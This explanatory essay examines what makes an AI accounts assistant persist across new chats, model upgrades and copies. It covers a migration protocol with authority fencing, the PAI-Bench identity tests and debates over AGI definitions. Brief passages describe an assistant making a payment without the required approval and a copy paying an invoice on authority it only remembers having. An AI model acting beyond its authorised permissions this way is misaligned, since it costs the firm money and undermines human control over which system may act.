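Which candidate we choose affects whether we count the assistant as the same one when the bookkeeper opens a new chat in February, the provider upgrades the model, or the firm makes a second copy.

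| What persists | New chat | Model upgrade | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same | Different | One model, used twice |
| Instance | Different | Different | Two instances |
| Conversation thread | Different, unless the history carries over | Same, if the conversation continues | Two branches with a shared past |
| Character | Same, if it responds in the same way | Depends on the new model | One character, shown twice |
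| Stored state and software | Same | Same | Two stores, alike at first |

The thread account of a working assistant is weakest when the user starts a new chat. The bookkeeper expects February's assistant to have the euro fact, and if it were missing, she would probably conclude that her assistant had a fault rather than that she had a new one. The stored-state account fits this expectation best. It also fits the upgrade, if the new model can use the old notes.

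Copying is a problem for every candidate that depends on memory. If each copy were numerically identical to the original, the copies would also be identical to each other, and so would be one assistant. But one copy may be posting an invoice while the other is idle. So either neither copy is the original, only one of them is, or what matters is something other than strict identity. The Chalmers and stored-state accounts both allow branching, and neither gives a reason within the memories themselves to favour one branch.

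### A design that treats the model as replaceable

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, turn stored state and its software into a design for agents that can move. They divide the persistent part at time *t* into three:

*P*ₜ = (*I*ₜ, *M*ₜ, *B*ₜ)

*I* is the identity record, which might contain the accounts assistant's name, its role and the people it works for. *M* is private memory, including the supplier file and unfinished work. *B* is the "body", a versioned package of code, prompts, tools, policies and tests. It would include the procedure for matching payments to invoices.

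Everything that runs this package is replaceable:

*E*ₜ = (*R*ₜ, *H*ₜ, *D*ₜ)

*R* is the model or other reasoner, *H* is the harness and *D* is the host machine. The chat accounts and other channels people use to reach the agent are replaceable too. A running agent is the persistent part attached to a particular set of these. If the firm moves from Slack to Telegram, the agent has a new channel. If the firm removes every channel, the agent still exists, but nobody can chat with it.

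Migration means moving the persistent part to a new model, harness, machine or channel. The three components don't all have to stay frozen. In a pure migration, the versions satisfy

*v*_I(*t*+1) = *v*_I(*t*), *v*_B(*t*+1) = *v*_B(*t*), *v*_M(*t*) ≼ *v*_M(*t*+1)

The symbol ≼ means that the new memory is a traceable continuation of the old one, so it may gain entries but can't be silently reset. If the firm also rewrites the body or gives the agent a new role, it must authorise that change separately.

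Zhao and Zhao set six conditions, or invariants, for a valid migration:

- **Identity and lineage.** The identity record and its traceable history stay the same unless someone with authority changes them.
- **Memory.** Memory and unfinished work continue from their recorded state.
- **Body.** The new host runs the same version of the software.
- **Authority.** At most one cooperating copy can act for the agent at a time.
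- **Capability.** Users can see any abilities gained or lost in the move, and these don't count as changes of identity.
- **Self-description.** The names of the model, machine or chat account don't replace the agent's own name.

Zhao and Zhao propose these conditions as an administrative rule for deciding which system counts as the authorised continuation. The new model doesn't have to write or reason like the old one, and they make no claim about consciousness, personhood or what an AI really is.

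### The six phases of a migration

Suppose the firm moves the assistant to another provider after it has posted 60 of the month's 140 invoices. The protocol has six phases:

1. **Quiesce and fence.** The old system stops accepting work and finishes or cancels what it is doing. It then advances a counter called the authority epoch, so that participating software rejects any action that carries the old number.
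2. **Checkpoint.** The software saves the identity and body versions, the memory and the pending work, including the 80 invoices still to post.
3. **Validate.** It checks the saved files against their hashes, which are short fingerprints of their contents. It also checks that the new host can do what the work requires, such as reach the ledger.
4. **Bind.** The new host connects to its own model, accounts and credentials.
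5. **Rehydrate.** It loads the saved state and opens fresh sessions with the model and harness.
6. **Verify and resume.** After a final set of checks, it takes a new authority epoch, resolves any action whose outcome is uncertain, and continues with invoice 61.

If the old system sent the entry for invoice 60 but stopped before it received confirmation, it may be unclear whether the entry was recorded. If the new system repeats the entry, the ledger may contain it twice. The design therefore has the system record each intended action with a unique key before carrying it out. The new system can then check whether the accounting software has the entry, or resend it under the same key if the software ignores duplicates. If neither is possible, the assistant has to stop and leave the question to a person.

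If a migration fails, the old system can resume only after someone has decided that no new one is active. Once the new system has started, the old one must stay fenced even if it comes back online.

### The tests

Zhao and Zhao implemented the design in an open-source body called Enoch. They moved one established agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, keeping the same harness and chat channel. On the laptop, they then replaced OpenAI's Codex harness running GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude Code running Claude Opus 5. Finally, they moved the chat channel from Slack to Telegram. Hashes confirmed that the identity record and the agent's existing memory had survived, as had the body version and the identifiers of 22 past tasks.

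The move to Claude Code most resembles a firm changing providers, and it shows that the stored state need not be tied to one company's model. But the researchers changed the model and harness together, so their effects can't be separated. No task was unfinished during these moves. An intact file also doesn't show that Opus 5 used the memory the same way GPT-5.6 Sol had.

A separate test did move an unfinished task from one machine to another. A model on a laptop put four records into a standard form, and the system saved the result and paused. A desktop then verified the saved result and computed the totals correctly. Both machines used the same kind of model and harness.

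The most systematic test moved small tasks from Codex to another AI system, Muse, and back. In each task, Codex first added three numbers. The system then paused the task and exported the agent, Muse multiplied the subtotal by a given number, and the agent returned to Codex. Codex then had to recall the result and two memory markers, one added before the move and one after. For example, if the three numbers were 3, 5 and 4 and the multiplier was 2, the subtotal would be 12 and the result 24.

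All five scheduled round trips succeeded on the first attempt, as did five matching controls that stayed in Codex. A qualifying trip before the series also passed. Every exported source was blocked from running again. An earlier pilot, which the researchers excluded from this series, needed an operator to recover it.

In another test, a Muse worker was killed after the system had sent a request but before a reply came back. Recovery paused the task without changing the saved work, and a second worker completed the task once. The system rejected a reply submitted under the first worker's request number. The test didn't cover a crash during an outside action such as a payment, where a mistake would be harder to undo.

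There is good evidence that the mechanism can work, but only weak evidence of how often it would. If the five trips were independent, five successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 45% at the usual 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/5)). They weren't fully independent, because an operator supervised them all and the Muse runs shared one conversation. The model behind Muse was unknown. The tasks required no tools, whereas an accounts assistant would have to move with an open ledger and half-matched payments.

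### PAI-Bench and behaviour

The same two researchers have a separate way to measure whether an agent acts in accordance with its identity record. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, introduce PAI-Bench, which distinguishes three abilities:

- recall, which means stating a fact from the record;
- composition, which means combining several facts into a suitable self-description;
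- enactment, which means applying the record's values to a new decision.

An accounts assistant might recall that large payments need approval and still make one without it. PAI-Bench tests for such failures using pairs of invented agents whose values conflict. Both agents get the same question, but the right choice for one is wrong for the other, so a model can't pass by giving the same sensible default answer for both. Other tests check whether an agent resists false claims about its identity, follows authorised changes to it, and returns to an earlier version when told to.

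Zhao and Zhao gave each of three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, 16 invented identities and ran 32 tests on each combination. The agents named the earlier agent they were descended from in all 48 combinations when asked directly, but in only one when asked to describe themselves and where they came from in four sentences.

The omission depended heavily on the prompt's wording. In a follow-up with eight identities, none of the open-ended self-descriptions included all three names under study (the agent's own, its parent's and the one it used for its human collaborator). When the prompt explicitly asked for these details, seven of the eight included all three. The near-total omission is therefore less worrying than it first appears, because the agents evidently had the facts and could reasonably have read "where you come from" as not asking for their parent agent's name.

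The startup text can also affect the self-description invariant. The software body's name appeared in 39 of the 48 self-descriptions, while the agent's own name appeared in only 14. In another follow-up, the researchers replaced the body's name in the startup text, and the number of agents that gave their own full name rose from one of eight to seven of eight. A migration that leaves the identity record untouched could therefore still change the name an agent gives if the new startup text has different labels.

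On the eight fully synthetic identities, the behaviour score was 56.2% with Luna, 56.8% with Terra and 79.7% with Sol. The body and harness were the same each time, so changing the model alone may substantially alter how well an agent acts on the same record. Each figure comes from one run of each test per identity, and the main grader was another AI model, GPT-6 Astra. When Claude Opus 5 regraded this set, its average overall score was 12.5 points lower, and the two graders gave exactly the same grade only 48.3% of the time.

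PAI-Bench has not yet measured behaviour before and after a migration, since its agents all started separately and none migrated. Zhao and Zhao propose giving an agent the same tests before and after it migrates. That would also require repeated runs without a migration, because a model's answers vary anyway. In practice, the firm could have the old and new systems close the same month's accounts, then compare the ledgers.

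### Two copies and one payment

Suppose the firm copies the assistant so that the bookkeeper and the owner can each have one. Both copies start with the same identity record, memory and body, and the same rule to ask before paying anything over £1,000.

On Tuesday the owner tells her copy to pay any invoice under £5,000 immediately, because early payment earns discounts. On Thursday the bookkeeper tells the other copy to hold all euro invoices until the owner approves them, because a supplier's bank details have changed. An invoice then arrives for €4,000 (£3,440), which the owner's copy would pay and the bookkeeper's would hold.

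At the end of the week, the firm wants one assistant again. Software can compare each copy with Monday's checkpoint. If only one copy changed an entry, such as a new supplier's address or the owner's preference for shorter statements, the software can keep the new version. If both changed the same entry, it can flag a conflict. But these two rules may be in different files, one about payment limits and the other about euro suppliers. Software that compares individual entries would then keep both, and the merged assistant would have instructions to pay the invoice and to hold it.

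Once someone notices the conflict, it has to be resolved before the memories can be merged. The assistant will hold the invoice if the latest instruction takes priority, or pay it if the more senior person's does. The bookkeeper's warning about the bank details is a good reason to hold this invoice, but it plays no part in either general rule. The safest approach is to keep both instructions, with their dates, authors and reasons, and ask the owner to decide. Zhao and Zhao leave the merging of diverged memories as an open problem.

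A merge can reconcile the notes, but it can't undo what the copies have already done. If the owner's copy paid the invoice on Friday morning, the money is gone whichever rule the merged notes keep.

The firm needs to settle which copy may act even earlier, on Monday, when their memories are still identical. Both would answer any question about the firm equally well, so a quiz can't identify the authorised one. If each took its memories as permission to pay, the firm could pay a £3,440 invoice twice. Permission depends on the firm's decision and on which system the bank will accept instructions from, so neither copy can acquire it by remembering that the original had it.

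Zhao and Zhao's authority epoch addresses this for copies whose software checks it. But someone who copies the whole directory also copies the epoch and perhaps the bank password, and a bank or other remote service doesn't check the epoch. The firm therefore has to choose which copy may pay, give that copy new credentials, and have the bank cancel the old ones.

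## Whether general capability requires a unified system with its own memory

People who say that a general AI "requires" unity or memory often conflate three claims. The first is that nobody should call a system general without them, which is a claim about the definition. The second is that the system would do worse work without them, which is a claim about causes. The third is that nobody could treat the system as one agent that answers for what it did, which is a claim about accountability. An argument can support one of these claims without supporting the others.

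### An AGI score with a tenth for memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this standard into ten abilities, including memory, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 signifies AGI. The division is based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results.

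| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Storage is the ability to take in something new and keep it. Retrieval mostly concerns what the model already knows. GPT-5 got its four retrieval points for producing ideas and words quickly, and none for avoiding invented answers. Storage accounts for 10 of the 43 points GPT-5 lacked, so a perfect storage score would have raised its total only from 57 to 67.

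A system that was perfect at everything except storage would score 90 and, by this definition, would not be AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the 90 would be misleading, because such a system would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores and not just the total. They also compare intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest part, but a simple sum doesn't behave like that engine. A geometric mean would come closer. If *p*ᵢ is the score on ability *i* as a fraction of the maximum, it is

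(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₁₀)^(1/10)

A system with nine perfect scores and 0 for storage has a geometric mean of 0, while its arithmetic mean is 90%. GPT-5's geometric mean would also be 0. If the first system scored 1% for storage, its geometric mean would be 63%, and at 10% it would be 79%. Which average to use depends on how far one thinks a strength can make up for a weakness.

### Why the test rules out notes

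In the storage test, an evaluator gives the AI some material, lets it go through 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, and then questions it in a new session with external tools disabled. Without the new session, the material might still be in the context window, and the test would measure working memory instead.

Four of the ten points are for linking previously unrelated things, such as a face and a name. Three are for remembering the gist of stories, films and past events, and three are for exact recall of things such as a phone number, a limerick or a circuit diagram. In one task, which is close to the euro case, a user mentions that they now weigh 160 pounds, not 155, and a week later the AI has to use the new figure, unprompted, to calculate their body-mass index.

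Hendrycks and colleagues disable tools to test whether a model has an ability or is substituting a different strength for it. They call such substitutes "capability contortions". One is a very long context window, which they think takes a lot of computation, strains the model's attention and can't cope with weeks of accumulated material. Another is retrieval from a store, which they think hides two weaknesses: the model can't reliably access what its weights already contain, and it has no private memory that grows with experience.

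Some of this is a causal claim, and the evidence since then is mixed. Models still lose accuracy on very long inputs. But the Bun port lasted 11 days using written guides instead of a model that learned as it worked, although a person supervised it throughout.

The argument has a gap as a claim about the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module, such as a LoRA adapter, that continually adjusts the weights. But an adapter can be a separate file that the operator loads before a session, just as a set of notes can. The adapter does differ from notes in changing how the model computes and not only what it reads, but the standard of a well-educated adult doesn't by itself make that difference decisive.

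### Testing a part or the whole assistant

People use GPT-5 through other software. ChatGPT already had an external memory when GPT-5 came out, so ChatGPT might have passed some of the storage tasks by using its saved notes. If the evaluators counted that memory as a tool, as the argument about retrieval implies, the score of zero describes only part of the product. A firm can't use that score to determine whether its assistant will have the euro fact in February.

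An ability is also hard to distinguish consistently from a substitute for one. GPT-5 took the test in "Auto" mode, which let OpenAI's router pass a question to the reasoning model. That model works through a problem in text before answering, which arguably uses a strength in language to make up for a weakness in reasoning, yet the resulting answers get full credit. The computation that retrieval requires can't be the reason to disqualify it, because long reasoning also requires a lot of computation.

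Auto mode also means that several models contributed to a single score. In practice, then, this definition accepts a system that routes queries among models, though it allots ten points to memory. Metaculus' definition requires a unified system but hardly any memory.

Excluding tools can still be sensible. A school may ban calculators from an arithmetic test, even though accountants use them, to find out what pupils can do alone. Similarly, researchers can use a score without tools to find which part of a system needs work, but they shouldn't treat it as a score for the whole system. They could report AGI scores both with and without external memory, much as ARC Prize published separate results for GPT-6 Astra's two harnesses.

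There seems to be no such pair of scores, or even a single score on this test for a system from 2026. On the definition's website, Hendrycks and colleagues list only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The Center for AI Safety, the research organisation where Hendrycks works, has a dashboard that tracks the industry's progress towards AGI by this definition. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* announced the dashboard in late 2025 but gave no AGI scores for the newest models at the time, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

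The same organisation has newer results for complete agents from its Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of paid freelance projects, from 23 job categories, that an agent can fully automate. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, compared with a best result of 2.5% when the index came out. The newer models also had better harnesses, so the gain isn't all due to the models themselves. Agents evidently became much more useful without anyone showing that they had gained the missing ability. But the index counts separate projects, so it doesn't show whether an agent would do a client's tenth job better than the first.

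### Otto's notebook and the supplier file

The best-known philosophical defence of external memory, *The Extended Mind* (1998), is older than language models. In it, Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who later proposed the memory thread, describe two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks up the address in a notebook he takes everywhere.

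Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If a process in someone's head would count as part of their thinking, they say, a process that does the same job shouldn't be disqualified just for taking place outside it. They don't extend this to every book on a shelf. Otto's notebook has four features:

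- he always has it with him and consults it whenever it is relevant;
- he can get at the information without difficulty;
- he trusts what he finds there automatically;
- the information is there because he consciously accepted it at some earlier time.

They were less sure that a belief needs the fourth feature than the other three.

A short profile that the harness puts into every session easily has the first two. A large store has them only if the software searches it when the supplier's invoice arrives and finds the right entry. A store that the assistant consults only in some months is more like a reference book than Otto's notebook.

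Automatic trust is more awkward, because a careful assistant shouldn't automatically trust entries that can go out of date. An assistant that checks the currency before converting will make fewer mistakes, but its file is less like a belief in Clark and Chalmers' sense. People double-check their own memories too, so this is probably a difference of degree.

The fourth feature is the most problematic. Otto wrote his own notes, and he has the same living body when he reads them. With the assistant, one instance wrote the note about euros in January and another reads it in February. The note is the assistant's own if the assistant is the stored state together with its software, but someone else's if the assistant is the instance reading it. The argument therefore can't establish that the assistant persists from month to month, because it has to assume this.

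It does weaken the case for ruling out notes as memory by definition. If we accept that Otto has a belief about the address, the file's location outside the weights is not enough reason to deny that the assistant remembers the currency.

### What a notebook doesn't teach

One such reason is that Otto's notebook gives him a fact, the address. He still has to read the entry, understand it and find his way through the streets, and writing more entries doesn't improve these skills. The bookkeeper's ability to spot unusual payments is a similar skill, and her written rules capture only part of it.

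This is the best argument for memory in the weights, but the storage test doesn't measure whether an AI improves with practice. Its sample tasks ask for names, stories, phone numbers, the order of past conversations, and procedures such as cleaning a table of data in three stated steps. A model with a well-kept file could in principle do all of them by looking up the record, as long as it could handle the images and sound. Khoja and Hiscott describe the missing ability as learning from experience and adapting behavior over the long term, which is much more than the sample tasks require.

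A system could thus pass the storage test because its weights kept new facts very well, yet be no better at matching payments in December than in January. Another might improve steadily from corrections but retain new facts poorly. The second would probably do a firm's bookkeeping better if it had a file for storing facts.

Some researchers would put learning at the centre of the definition. In Musser's September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the AI researcher Joscha Bach says that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they have. By that standard, a model that has read much of the internet wouldn't be much closer to true intelligence if it were given notes, or if it stored new facts in its weights at great expense.

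### Many services, or a network of agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, argued in detail that general capability does not require a unified system. He proposed thinking of AI as services, each of which does a bounded task and returns a result, and objected to the common picture of advanced AI as one agent that learns to do everything. For example, one service might translate a contract and another might check its arithmetic.

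A fixed collection of services wouldn't be general, because someone will eventually need something that none of them can do. Drexler argues that AI can increasingly develop new services as well. Suppose a firm wants a forecast of next month's cash, and no existing service makes one. A development service would gather the data, train or assemble a forecaster, test it and add it to the collection. The system as a whole can handle new tasks without any single part needing that ability. Drexler claims that general capability doesn't require a unified agent, not that such an agent is impossible.

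In his picture, the system can improve by using pooled experience from many users to develop the next version of a service, so the copy that closes one firm's books needs no memory of its own. Cursor's frequent updates to its coding model work somewhat like this, although that model is much broader than a service with one narrow task.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, suggests that general capability may first appear in groups of coordinating agents with complementary skills, none of which is generally capable alone. They call this "patchwork AGI". The hypothesis is bolder than Drexler's argument because it concerns what might come first, while his was mainly about what is possible. Nobody would need to design the group as a whole. It might form when agents from several companies start buying services from one another.

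Tomašev and colleagues are mostly concerned with safety. If they are right, a laboratory could test every model it makes, find none of them dangerous, and miss what the models can do together. They propose controlled markets in which agents trade under rules, with audits, reputations and human oversight. A definition that admits only unified systems could lead people to look for the risk in individual models rather than in groups of them.

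Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* has a useful case for the definitional question. The people of one planet are packs of wolf-like animals that exchange thoughts by sound. A single animal is about as intelligent as a wolf, but a pack can hold a conversation. It would be odd to deny that a pack is intelligent just because its members are separable. However, the members share thoughts so quickly that they are more like the experts inside one network than like services that send each other files.

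### The case for one integrated agent

A supporter of integration can accept all this and still argue that separate parts will do worse on new problems. Services exchange the information their designers expected to be useful. A new problem may depend on a combination of information that nobody expected, and the relevant details may never leave the part that detected them.

Fraud is a good example. Suppose that 1 invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent, and that three things are slightly odd about the latest one: the supplier's bank details are new, the invoice number is out of sequence, and the covering email is unusually urgent. Each oddity makes fraud five times as likely, and they are independent. A service that sees only one of them calculates odds of

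1/999 × 5 ≈ 0.005

or a probability of about 0.5%. If each service raises an alarm at 5%, none of them will. An agent that sees all three calculates odds of

1/999 × 5 × 5 × 5 ≈ 0.125

which is a probability of about 11%, and it holds the payment.

Drexler's side can answer that the services could report probabilities instead of alarms, and another service could combine them. That works for kinds of fraud someone has already thought of, but an integrated agent has the advantage in unanticipated cases, as long as it uses what is in its context window.

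The history of language models also supports integration to some extent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues in Musser's article that "We got AGI when we started to have language". A network has to learn a great deal about the world to predict the next word of any text, and he sees no clean separation between its language and its reasoning. On this account, generality came from training one network on almost everything, which fits badly with a picture of many narrow services. But he also points out that today's models call on other modules where they are weak, so the products people use partly vindicate Drexler.

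### What the GPT-5 router suggested to practitioners

The dispute became practical in August 2025, when many users discovered that GPT-5 in ChatGPT was several models behind a router. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) collected the views of people who study or build such systems on whether several models could together count as AGI.

Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the software company Anyscale, said it is hard to build one model that is best at everything. A system with several models also lets a company upgrade one without retraining the rest. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought routing would last, partly because companies can keep using older models for questions whose answers don't change. But he suspected, though he could not confirm it, that GPT-5's router sometimes split a query between models and that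 combining their answers introduced small contradictions.

Another of You's reasons for expecting many models was that the performance of single models was levelling off. Later results have weakened that reason. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. His economic argument doesn't depend on a plateau, since a cheap model is still the sensible choice for an easy question.

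Aiden Chaoyang He, co-founder of the AI company TensorOpera, expected developers to alternate between combining specialised models through routing and consolidating them into one, depending on costs and computing power. This seems more plausible than either design permanently replacing the other. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, doubted that anything close to AGI would be "literally" one set of weights, but said "that's fine" if a collection of models feels like AGI.

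Falcon's remark is about the definition of AGI, so it doesn't conflict with You's worry about contradictions, which is about causes. A collection of models could count as AGI and still make mistakes that a single model would avoid.

### Who answers for the accounts

A very capable assistant may still be impossible to hold to account. If an auditor asks in December why a January invoice for €4,000 appears as £3,440, the assistant can answer as one agent only if it has access to what it did and why, and if someone can correct the conversion rule and have the correction apply everywhere.

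An AI system does not need to be a single network to explain its past decisions. A company can answer for its accounts even though no employee knows everything in them, because it keeps records and authorises particular people to decide and speak for it. A team of models with a shared log and one decision-maker could do something similar. A single network with no log might do worse, since it would have to reconstruct its reasons for earlier decisions without a record of them.

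Accountability requires memory, and notes are better evidence in an audit than changes to a model's weights, even though notes score zero on the storage test. The auditor can read a dated note saying that the supplier bills in euros, see who supplied the information, and check when it stopped being true. None of this is possible with a change spread over thousands of weights. The firm can't escape legal responsibility by pointing to either kind of memory.

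It also matters which system gets the credit for an achievement. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. Around the same time, OpenAI announced a proposed proof of a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that, by OpenAI's account, a more capable internal model produced the proof and GPT-6 Astra formalised and checked it. If the proof holds up, it is an achievement of two systems and doesn't show that Astra could have produced it alone.

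Customers could use Astra but not the internal model, so combining the two models' abilities would describe a system that nobody could use. If a customer could send one request and have both models work on it, it would be fair to credit the combined product with the proof, so this objection doesn't rest on a preference for single networks.

### Disagreements about words and about results

A disagreement is verbal if both sides expect the same behaviour and differ only over what to call it. Two people may agree that the assistant posts £3,440 with the supplier file and £4,000 without it, yet disagree about whether the file is memory or a tool. More evidence about invoices won't settle that. The same goes for whether a system with a score of 90 is AGI, or whether a router and two models make one system. Musser notes that, by some older definitions, AGI arrived several years ago. The AGI Society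 says there is no generally accepted empirical test for it, so people can choose different definitions without making a factual mistake.

Disagreements over the meaning of "AGI" can still have consequences. A contract or forecast may depend on the definition, and a laboratory that aims for a high AGI score will work on different problems from one that aims to automate freelance jobs. In those cases the parties need to agree on a definition in advance.

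An experiment could help settle the disagreement over whether notes can replace learning in the weights. A developer could give two copies of a model the same 1,000 payments to match, with a bookkeeper's corrections. One copy would keep notes and the other would train on the corrections. Both would then match 200 new payments, with the same limit on computing. If notes are enough, the copies should do about equally well. If skill needs to go into the weights, the trained copy should do better, especially on cases that no written rule covers. The developer would also have to check whether the training had damaged the model's other abilities, as it often does in small models.

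Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The other nine abilities add up to at most 90, so such a model would need to earn more than half of the storage points with tools disabled. If companies keep relying on external memory because it works well enough and is easier to correct, scores should stay lower, even if agents come to do most office work.

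The different views about unity also lead to different predictions. If Drexler is right, systems of specialised parts should keep up with the best integrated agent on tasks that nobody prepared them for, at equal cost. If integration matters as much as the fraud example suggests, these systems should fall behind the integrated agent on problems whose clues are scattered among the parts. If the patchwork hypothesis is right, some group of agents should pass a broad test of general ability before any single agent does. To check this, evaluators would have to test groups as well as individual models, and give the single agent as much computing power as the group.
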